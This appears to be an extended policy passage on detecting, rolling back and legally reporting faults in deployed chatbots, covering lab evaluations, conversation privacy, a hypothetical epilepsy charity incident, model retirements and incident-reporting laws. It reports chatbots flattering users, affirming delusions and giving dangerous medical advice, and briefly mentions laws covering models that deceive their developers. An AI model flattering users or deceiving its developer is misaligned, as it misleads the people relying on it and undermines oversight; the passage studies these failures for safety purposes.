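This table overstates how well a real monitoring programme would have done, because it relies on hindsight. Writing the right probe is easy once Maxwell has shown which question to ask. DPD's staff might have tested a hundred questions about parcels without thinking to ask for a poem. The estimates are most believable where the dangerous subject was also the chatbot's main subject, as with dieting for Tessa, chest pain for Babylon and employment law for New York.

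Cursor is the weakest entry, because no one could have written a probe about a bug they didn't yet understand. Someone reading the support replies might have noticed several customers asking the same new question, but the founders were already investigating the bug and might have found the bot's answers just as quickly.

### What the laboratories now run

OpenAI and Anthropic say they have adopted most of these methods since 2025. Besides replay and its online trials, OpenAI runs the tests of emotional reliance and mental health that it introduced in October 2025. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) also lists human review of cases involving possible harm to others.

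In 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can use them later if a serious concern arises. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in difficult cases spread over several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note about someone's suicidal thoughts could affect how ChatGPT treats that person in unrelated conversations.

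Anthropic uses its crisis classifier, long simulated conversations and a form of replay. In the replay, a new model continues real conversations that users shared through the feedback button, starting from the point where an older model had often done badly. In conversations about suicide and mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 4.1. In conversations that tested whether it could recover from sycophancy, it corrected course only 10% of the time. Anthropic published this result and attributes it partly to having made the model less argumentative. When these evaluations or its detection systems reveal a problem, Anthropic can adjust the system prompt of a model already in service or change how it trains the next one.

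Outside tests suggest that some safeguards work less well than the announcements imply. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media found that protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as promised. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are far too few to estimate how often the alerts fail, but OpenAI could run the same test on thousands of accounts.

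OpenAI also lets people at risk of suicide name someone they trust for support. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that setting up this feature may be difficult for a person in crisis. Detecting distress is of limited use if the user never found the menu needed to set up the help that follows.

### Who may read the conversations

All of these methods except probes and expert tests use what people told a chatbot in private, which is a serious objection to them. In Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a reviewer named Sarah says she felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. Her team was tiny and could not keep up with the disturbing material, so users gave up some of their privacy without getting timely help.

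False alarms add to the intrusion. With the first classifier described above, 94% of the people whose chats a reviewer opened would have shown no signs of psychosis or mania. People who know that strangers may read their messages might also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and some of them have nobody else to tell. Stored conversations can later reach people the user never expected, as the sale of Character.AI showed.

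One reply is that software can do most of the monitoring without anyone reading the chats. Anthropic's banner, for example, appears automatically, and a reviewer need not see the chat. This protects users from curious staff, but not from a leak or a court order if the company keeps a record of the alarms.

Companies can also remove names and other identifying details before anyone studies the conversations. OpenAI did this automatically for its replay research and reported only aggregate findings. Removing these details works reasonably well for short exchanges on topics such as recipes. Moore and colleagues had eight people check their 20-message excerpts by hand after software had removed the identifiers, and concluded that reliable anonymity was not feasible for longer excerpts. The conversations that most need study are the hardest to anonymise, because someone who talks to a chatbot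 for weeks will mention details such as their street, their employer or a relative's illness.

Consent is a better answer where it is practical. OpenAI limited its replays to users who let it use their data to improve models, and Anthropic used conversations people had chosen to send. But people who refuse may differ from those who agree. Someone who believes that ChatGPT is telling them a dangerous secret may well switch off data sharing or use temporary chats, which the replay study left out. A company that relies on consent alone will probably underestimate this kind of harm.

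The privacy objection is weakest when the company already keeps the conversations for its own purposes. Character.AI stored every exchange and trained its models on them, so searching those records for children in danger would have intruded little further on users' privacy. The objection is stronger for a charity or clinic that could operate without keeping records. NEDA could have started with probes, which expose nobody's messages, and told visitors plainly that specialists would read a sample of conversations for safety, though some visitors would have left as a result.

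## Preparing a rollback, and what a rollback costs

A charity that finds a dangerous answer in its transcripts still has to stop the chatbot from repeating it. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore an earlier version of ChatGPT in April 2025, even though it had the old model ready and its own engineers to do the work. If an operator has no saved version, no off switch and nobody authorised to shut the chatbot down, it has to arrange these while users are still getting bad advice.

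### A toolkit for dangerous models

In 2023 most public work on controlling powerful AI models dealt with tests before release. O'Brien and colleagues asked what a developer could do about a model that turned out to be dangerous once people were using it. They adapted the stages of incident response from computer security and listed five kinds of correction, which a developer can combine. Milder versions of all five have appeared in real incidents:

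| Correction | Examples in the toolkit | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some people, or admit only approved ones | Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors |
| Limit the amount of use | Cap the number of prompts in a given time | Character.AI first gave minors two hours a day |
| Restrict abilities | Filter answers, restart long sessions | Google removed two health summaries |
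| Restrict purposes | Forbid risky uses, narrow the model to one task | New York City seemed to narrow its chatbot's topics |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, and earlier ones if they may share the fault | NEDA withdrew Tessa |

The paper is about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, and suggests restarting long sessions to limit what a model can do. For a chatbot that talks to people in distress, restarting might also help when safeguards weaken over a long conversation.

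Much of the advice on preparation also suits a small operator. Developers should decide in advance what evidence triggers a correction and who may order one. They should agree on a substitute service with customers whose users an outage could harm, and warn those customers first when something goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues include developers of mental health apps among these customers, so a health charity's vendor could reasonably ask its model provider for the same arrangements.

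By late 2025, at least two companies had reported having such arrangements. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said it could roll back models globally and had response leads and staff on call. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it could restore an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, had tested this in the past year and had held at least one live drill. It also reported having a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster.

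Smaller operators have fewer examples to follow. Gekker and colleagues want response plans that reflect the chain of companies behind each AI service, but the field still has to develop them. Lonkar (2026) gives the most detailed recent advice on rollback in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, a theoretical paper on AI systems that rewrite their own prompts and memories. Lonkar tested the paper's statistical method only in simulation, but the practical advice applies to any chatbot whose parts change. Staff should try the whole recovery procedure before they need it, because an instruction to restore the old prompt is not enough.

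### What has to exist beforehand

A saved version must include everything that shapes an answer: the exact model, the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the filters and the settings. Lonkar also includes the versions of any connected tools and the steps needed to move stored data back. If staff restore the old prompt but keep the new model, they create a combination that nobody has tested.

Saving only the most recent version is risky, because a chatbot can get worse in steps too small to notice. Suppose a charity accepts an update if its share of safe answers is at most one percentage point below the previous version's. After six updates the chatbot could be six points worse, having passed every comparison. Lonkar's remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed reference version, and to require a separate test before anyone changes the reference. If ε is the loss allowed against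 the current reference, and ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the losses allowed at each change of reference, the total loss since the first reference is at most

ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …

as long as the tests are reliable and measure the same thing throughout. The charity can then see how much decline it has agreed to.

It also needs a switch that turns off generated answers but keeps the leaflets, scripted menu, phone number and other parts of the service running. DPD had something close to this when it disabled only the AI part of its chatbot.

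Agreeing on thresholds in advance saves staff from debating them during an incident. One credible report of advice that could seriously injure someone might be enough to justify turning off generated answers, while a wrong opening time only needs correcting that week. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore them, and suggest shutting a model down only when the evidence is strong. That makes sense for a model that thousands of other services depend on. A health charity can act on much weaker evidence, because turning off a small chatbot for an afternoon causes very little disruption.

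Someone on duty must be free to use the switch without asking permission. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a security team leader shuts down a model early in the morning because the written plan allows it and the chief executive is asleep. They also point to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. Turning the chatbot back on should be harder and require two people, one of them clinically qualified.

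When the chatbot is off, some of its users will want to talk to a person. If it normally handles 200 conversations a day and one user in ten phones instead, staff will get 20 extra calls. At 15 minutes each, that is five hours of work a day. A charity that still has a helpline can staff those calls, but NEDA was about to close its helpline when it withdrew Tessa.

The vendor's contract should require notice, perhaps 14 days, and the charity's agreement before any change to the model, prompt, documents or features. Urgent fixes that only make the chatbot more cautious should be exempt, because this requirement could delay them. The contract should also require the vendor to keep the previous version working for some months and to preserve records on request. O'Brien and colleagues warn that minimum uptime guarantees can pressure a company to restart a dangerous model, so the contract should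 suspend them during an incident. The contract doesn't bind the model provider, so the vendor can give only as much notice of the provider's changes as it receives.

To check that the plan works, staff could rehearse it twice a year, at least once at a weekend, by restoring the saved version on a test copy and timing how long it takes. They may find that a password has expired or that the person named in the plan has left.

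### Hour by hour at an imagined charity

The figures in this hypothetical example are invented. A charity for people with epilepsy has a chatbot that handles 200 conversations a day. At 10:00 on a Monday, with the charity's consent, the vendor moves the chatbot to a newer model that has passed the charity's 50 probe conversations. At 10:00 on Thursday, a nurse phones the helpline to report that the chatbot told her patient he could stop taking his tablets because he had gone six months without a seizure. Stopping epilepsy medicine suddenly can cause severe seizures.

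| Time since the call | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Save the nurse's screenshot and phone the duty manager | Helpline worker |
| 15 minutes | Turn off generated answers; leaflets, menu and phone number stay | Duty manager, alone |
| 30 minutes | Stop routine deletion; copy the conversations, prompt, documents and settings, and record the model version | Vendor |
| 1 hour | Put a notice on the chat page, add a helpline worker, warn other operators that use the new model | Duty manager and vendor |
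| 1 to 4 hours | Put the patient's question to the new and old models many times | Clinician and vendor |
| 4 to 6 hours | Search all conversations since Monday and read the likely ones | Clinician |
| 6 to 9 hours | Contact the people who got the bad advice | Nurse |
| 24 to 32 hours | Read the remaining conversations; run all the probes, plus new ones about stopping medicine, on the old version | Three staff members |
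| 48 hours | Reopen with the old version for one visitor in ten; staff answer medicine questions | Director and clinician |
| Day 7 | Reopen for everyone | Director and clinician |
| Day 14 | Publish a review and add the new probes to the regular set | Director |

The duty manager pauses the chatbot without waiting for the clinician to confirm the fault. A three-hour pause affects about 25 visitors, who can still use the leaflets and the phone number. Even if four in five alarms are false, the charity needlessly inconveniences about 100 people for each real fault it stops.

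The vendor copies the records before anyone repairs the software, since a restoration can overwrite the settings that explain the fault.

The new model gives the dangerous answer in 3 of 20 test attempts. Even if the charity had included this question among its 50 probes, a single run would probably have missed the fault. The old model never gives that answer in 300 attempts, but its true rate could still be as high as 1%, so staff keep answering medicine questions themselves until the full reopening.

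A search for words about stopping or missing tablets finds 60 conversations, which take an hour and a half to read. Nine contain the bad advice. Reading the other 540 takes 13.5 hours, split between three people, and turns up two more cases. In both, the user had misspelt the drug's name. With 11 cases in total, the fault was reaching nearly four people a day.

Six of these eleven people had left contact details. The nurse asks each of them whether they have changed their medication, and doesn't mention epilepsy in voicemails because someone else might hear them. The charity can reach the other five only through the notice. It could reach more people by adding an optional box where visitors agree to be contacted about a wrong answer, though some would give up their anonymity to use it.

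No public account of the twelve cases compared earlier describes an operator contacting everyone who had received a bad answer. There is slightly more evidence of operators preserving logs, since Cass and Babylon could both search past conversations, but they may just have kept their ordinary records. Nobody has reported an operator deliberately making a sealed copy of the conversations and the software for an investigation.

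### What an earlier version may not fix

The charity in the example was lucky that its old model was sound. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 restored a version, known internally as GG, that users had already called too flattering. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the developer will not restore any earlier models until it has checked them for the same fault.

Tessa would have been difficult to roll back. Restoring the software Cass ran before its 2022 upgrade would have removed the generated answers, but according to Cass, the snack advice that Monika Ostroff reported was prewritten, so the older version might have contained it too. NEDA would have needed to restore the researchers' version, if a copy still existed.

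The old model may also be gone. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Anthropic shut off three Claude 3 models two months after announcing their retirement. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.5's removal from ChatGPT for 14 October 2026, less than six months after its release, according to Дорошенко's *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*. Operators that reach a model through a vendor often get longer, but they should record the provider's shutdown date with each saved version and test a replacement well before then. An operator can instead keep its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. No provider can take that copy away, but the operator must pay for the computers and expertise to run it. The scripted menu needs no language model, so it remains available when a model is retired.

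Many chatbots keep notes about each user, and a new version may store them in a format the old one cannot read. Lonkar suggests either restoring a snapshot of the notes from before the update or converting the new notes back to the old format. Restoring a snapshot loses anything users have said since, which in a health service could include a newly discovered allergy. Converting the notes keeps that information but may also keep errors the faulty model wrote down. If a flattering model has recorded that a user made a historic discovery, the restored model will read that note and may go along with it. Someone should therefore check the notes written during the incident before the restored model can read them.

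Even a technically perfect restoration may feel wrong to someone attached to the chatbot. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, argues that users recognise a particular AI by its manner and their shared history, among other things. In a short experiment Ru cites, an artificial character moved between bodies, and its memory of earlier interactions was not enough for people to judge it the same individual. It is uncertain how far this applies to text chatbots, and Ru offers the argument as a theory to test.

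### Replika's change of February 2023

Replika is an app whose users create a chatbot companion and often treat it as a friend or partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role play for all users worldwide, without warning. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, the company let users who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version.

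*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141 after the update, but the forums also became four times as busy, so the share of posts is a fairer measure than the count. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%). This is a large relative increase in a small number, and contented users may not have posted. But the reaction was serious enough that moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

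De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the option to undo an update would help. They asked 320 companion-app users to imagine an update and rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn their original companion.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |

The option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning by about a quarter when the companion had changed. When it had not changed, the option increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Operators should therefore be careful about advertising a rollback to users whose chatbot was never affected. People were reacting to an imagined loss, and their reactions to a real one may be stronger or weaker.

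### Thirty disruptions and the end of GPT-5.6

Replika was not unusual. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 events from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed or closed a chatbot that people used for companionship. In half of them, the company acted for safety or legal reasons. In 20 of the 30, users got no adequate explanation beforehand, and in 22 the company offered no practical help, such as a copy of their conversations, a refund or temporary access to the old version.

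For 19 of these events, Do and colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before with those from the 14 days after. Anxiety, stress and suicidal expression rose immediately across the events. Several measures rose more when the change cut off a way of relating to the chatbot and when the company gave no practical help. The study measured the language of whole forums, so some of the increase may come from distressed people posting more, and two weeks is too short to show how long the distress lasted. Still, a company can prepare practical help. It also helps to warn users. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, a warning before an AI interaction ended reduced people's sense of loss, especially among the most attached.

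OpenAI is now retiring another model, GPT-5.6, which it released to the public on 9 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). In November it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 23 December, with GPT-6.2 Sol as the default (Qué!, 2026, *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto*). Users protested on X that they were losing their favourite model, with comments such as "this is painful", and called the replacement inferior (Blake, 2026, *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*).

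Protests on X cannot show how many people mind. Some protesters may simply find the new model worse for their work. Others may be attached to a model that will have been available for only five and a half months. Lasting attachment to GPT-4o was also partly political. Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts about its loss and found that being denied a choice helped turn private grievances into a movement.

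Popularity is also a poor guide to which model is safe to keep. The August version of GPT-5.6 did worse than its predecessor in simulated long conversations about self-harm. If OpenAI found a serious fault in GPT-6.2 Sol in January, GPT-5.6 would be an obvious model to restore, but OpenAI would need to review those results first.

### Sudden or gradual withdrawal

How long an operator can safely wait before a rollback depends on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can reverse it. An airline can refund a passenger who relied on a wrong fare rule, but a charity cannot undo a seizure that a user has after following its chatbot's advice. How much a sudden shutdown hurts users depends on what alternatives they have. DPD's customers disliked its chatbot and could still contact staff without it, whereas someone whose closest companion was a Replika had no obvious substitute.

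Suppose, as an invented example, that a fault in a companion app seriously harms two users a week, and that closing the app overnight would put ten others in crisis. If four weeks of notice and support prevented six of those crises, closing at once would still be better, because the fault would harm eight more people during the wait. If two weeks prevented five crises, waiting would be slightly better, because the fault would harm four more people. If the fault harmed ten people a week, an immediate shutdown would be justified in either case.

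Operators rarely have such figures, but they can often avoid an all-or-nothing choice. They can immediately close the app to new users, who have not yet become attached to the chatbot, and block the dangerous subject for everyone the same day. Existing users can then have a few weeks to save their conversations, say goodbye and find other support. This works only if the operator can isolate the fault. If a model encourages delusions in many kinds of conversation, the operator has no single subject to block, and users who are already in danger need a safer model or a person immediately.

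Companies have much more time when they retire a model for ordinary product reasons. Lai suggests, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, that companies plan for each model's end, with optional access to the old model or a way to carry parts of the relationship forward. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 users about four weeks' notice, and could have told them the likely retirement date when it released the model. Optional access is a bad idea when a model is withdrawn because it is dangerous, since the most attached users are the most likely to accept the offer.

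The danger the regulator described in Replika's case concerned minors. The company could have blocked minors from sexual content at once, suspended that content for anyone whose age it could not establish, and told confirmed adults what was changing and for how long. If its age checks were too weak for this in February 2023, as they may have been, a sudden suspension for everyone was defensible. Failing to explain the suspension was still indefensible, because a message in the app would have taken an hour to write and put no child at risk.

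## Legal duties to report incidents and correct a service

Replika's developer changed its chatbot after a regulator intervened, but most of the other operators had no clear duty to report problems to any authority. Although several new laws now cover chatbots, as of December 2026 the duties to report incidents apply mainly to medical devices and the largest AI models. The laws on companion chatbots require safeguards but very little reporting, and none of the rules below covers ordinary customer service.

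| Rule and start date | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device reporting, in force | Manufacturer, to the FDA | Possible link to a death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Civil fines for serious or knowing breaches |
| US device corrections, in force | Manufacturer, to the FDA | A correction or recall that reduces a health risk | 10 working days | Civil fines |
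| British device rules, 16 June 2025 | Manufacturer, to the MHRA | An incident that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | 2, 10 or 15 days, by severity | Criminal offence |
| EU high-risk systems, in practice 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Provider, to a national authority | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days, by severity | National penalties; in some cases up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
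| EU rules for the largest models, 2 August 2025 | Model provider, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident, defined as above | Without undue delay | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, since August 2026 |
| California SB 243, 1 January 2026 | Operator, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | None; a yearly return | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York companion law, 5 November 2025 | Nobody | None | None | Up to $15,000 a day for missing safeguards |
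| California SB 53, 1 January 2026 | Developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, 1 January 2027 | Developer, to a state office | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### When a chatbot is a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Regulators judge that intention largely from the maker's claims, so one chatbot can be a medical device while another that gives the same advice is not. In 2016 Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, and the FDA does not regulate most other low-risk wellness products. British law uses a similar test of medical purpose.

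The manufacturer of a device must report some malfunctions even if nobody was hurt. A separate FDA rule normally requires the manufacturer to report a software patch or rollback made to reduce a risk to health. The FDA can order a recall if the danger is serious. These duties usually fall on the vendor. Hospitals must also report deaths, but a charity that offers somebody else's chatbot on its website generally has no such duty.

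Britain's 2025 rules put detailed reporting deadlines into law. If a symptom checker registered as a device, as Babylon's was, suggested a panic attack to someone with signs of a heart attack, its maker would probably have to tell the MHRA within 15 days, even if the person came to no harm. The public might still not find out, since the MHRA kept its worries about Babylon private because of confidentiality.

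### Europe's postponed duty

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability and enabling quick action. The provider must also investigate and correct the fault. During its investigation, it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could spoil the evidence, which is another reason to save a sealed copy before a rollback.

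Under the Act, the vendor is usually the "provider" and the operator is the "deployer". A deployer must tell the provider and the authority about a serious incident. But an organisation that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes a provider, so a charity that rebrands a vendor's triage chatbot could take on a provider's full duty without realising it.

The Commission originally expected these duties to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that other duties kept their dates unless the amendments specifically changed them. Article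 73 may therefore be formally in force, but there are no high-risk systems to report on until the definitions apply.

Even then, chatbots already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Whether a new language model counts as such a change will matter greatly to vendors that switch models every few months. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For medical devices, Article 73 will cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's separate device rules already require reports of injuries.

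The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have been required to report incidents since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign it agree to report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, to send updates every four weeks and to file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They also agree to watch the news and research for incidents and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. In late 2025 the institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

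### Companion chatbots in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service. Operators must have and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and describe their protocols.

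That number could easily mislead readers. Character.AI's crisis pop-up rarely appeared when testers expressed suicidal intent. A similar fault would produce a low count, and readers might conclude that few users were in danger.

New York's law is simpler and does not require operators of AI companions to report incidents. The New York State Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires them to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

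California went further on 10 September 2026, when the governor signed Adam's Law. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), contains several duties that start on 1 July 2027 for operators that admit children:

- They must give outsiders a public way to report an incident involving a risk to children.
- Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, they must assess its risks to children and reduce them.
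- If they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, they must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

Prosecutors can seek $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over several of the safeguards, but not over a missing reporting channel. A company that knows a child has died does not have to tell the state. The attorney general must open a complaints channel for consumers by January 2028, so the state may first learn of a death from the child's parents.

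The law also seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for known minors. It deletes SB 243's special protections for them, including the break reminders, and sets no later date for the deletion. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, and the replacement safeguards begin six months after that.

### Laws written for catastrophes

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful models. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, and cases in which a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt. Developers would also have to report injuries caused with a stolen model and some kinds of cases in which a model deceives its developer.

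New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). The Act's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also cut New York's maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures.

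Neither law was meant for the harms described here. Even if ChatGPT contributed to every death alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI, the deaths would not count as a single catastrophe because they followed separate conversations over many months.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal state laws by itself, so operators still have to comply with them unless a court or Congress intervenes.

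### What the cases would trigger today

Tessa is the hardest case to classify. Its designers meant it to prevent eating disorders, and preventing a disease is a medical purpose. If Tessa was a medical device, Cass would have had 30 days to tell the FDA once it learned that the chatbot was giving advice that could seriously injure a user. But there is no sign that anyone treated it as one, and the FDA might have regarded it as low-risk wellness software. Cass and NEDA probably would not have to report the same fault today.

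OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 would not trigger a report in the United States either. In Europe, the company would have to tell the AI Office only if it found a reasonable likelihood that the model had led to a death or serious harm. It might have to report, for example, if a user stopped his medication after ChatGPT praised the idea and then ended up in hospital. The rule on the largest models does not specify whether an injury outside the EU counts, and most of the known distress cases were in North America.

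Adam's Law addresses the April fault more directly, but only for children. From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery" of child users. An update like April's would probably count as a substantial modification, so OpenAI would have to assess its risks before release. Such a requirement might have led the company to write the sycophancy test it lacked.

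Whether OpenAI must report failures in ChatGPT Health depends heavily on the tool's stated purpose. OpenAI says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. If it were a medical device, Mount Sinai's finding that it repeatedly told a patient with a dangerous asthma attack to wait would probably count as a reportable malfunction, since the same advice could kill a real patient. The paper appeared on 23 February 2026, so the report would have been due by 25 March at the latest. As a general health tool, ChatGPT Health had no such deadline, even though it gives patients the same advice.

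New York City's MyCity chatbot would not trigger any of these duties, because it was not a device, a companion or a frontier model, and it explained the law to businesses without deciding anyone's rights. In December 2025 the state's governor signed a bill that aims to make public bodies disclose details of their AI use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025). Disclosing that a chatbot exists is useful, but it would not have alerted waiters to the chatbot's wrong answers about tips.

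Consumer law and liability are the main legal constraints on MyCity's commercial equivalents. The Air Canada ruling made the airline pay for its chatbot's careless answer. In Britain, the competition regulator can now fine companies that mislead consumers up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so European claimants should avoid much of the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. These rules give companies a reason to be careful, but they take effect after the harm, and customers who never learn that an answer was wrong will not sue.

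### Whether more faults should be reportable

One argument for wider reporting is that operators could learn from each other's faults. Suppose ten charities use the same vendor's chatbot, and each has a one-in-ten chance of noticing a new fault in any week. A charity on its own would take ten weeks on average to notice the fault. If the first to notice had to report it and the vendor had to warn the rest, all ten would know after about a week and a half on average. Cass had other customers when Tessa failed, and they had no public register where they could look up the failure.

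The other argument is that outsiders such as Watkins need somewhere to send a warning when the operator ignores it. Senator Padilla's office lists an incident reporting mechanism among the main provisions of Adam's Law, which he wrote (Office of Senator Padilla, 2026). Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* recommends mandatory reporting of safety evaluations and protocols, access for outside auditors, and separate legal categories for therapy products and general chatbots. These measures would help, but reports on evaluations might not mention an incident that the evaluations had missed.

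Industry groups mostly object to the cost and timing of chatbot laws in general. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023*, the American Innovators Network argued that a companion bill to Adam's Law would put disproportionate costs on startups, while the Children's Advocacy Institute thought the bill did too little for children. A coalition that includes TechNet, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026), opposed expanding SB 243 before anyone had seen how it worked in practice.

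These duties burden small operators, but exempting them has drawbacks. Adam's Law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its independent audits until 2032. That would have included Character.AI, whose revenue was far below the limit. A short form would be a better concession. The RAISE Act's reports need only four items, which IRMI lists as the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A charity could fill in a similar form in an hour.

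Over-reporting is the more serious problem. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If each of them generated a report, one week would bring more reports than the FDA received for all medical devices in an average year from 2015 to 2019. It is also often impossible to tell from a conversation whether the chatbot made the person worse. The FDA's device rule partly avoids this difficulty because a manufacturer reports that its product may have contributed to harm, without admitting that it did. Companies facing dozens of lawsuits may still hesitate to put that possibility in writing.

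Regulators could avoid both problems by requiring one report per fault instead of one per conversation, and by extending the FDA's rule on corrections to chatbots used for health or emotional support. An operator would report each time it withdrew, patched or rolled back a chatbot to prevent serious harm. NEDA, OpenAI and Character.AI would each have had to report at least once, without first proving that their chatbot had injured anyone.

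An operator that corrects nothing would still report nothing, and could avoid awkward discoveries by not looking for problems. The rule would therefore need to let outsiders report problems to a regulator as well as to the operator. The regulator should also publish the substance of the reports it receives. Adam's Law keeps full audit reports sent to the attorney general confidential, and the public gets only a high-level summary on the operator's own website.
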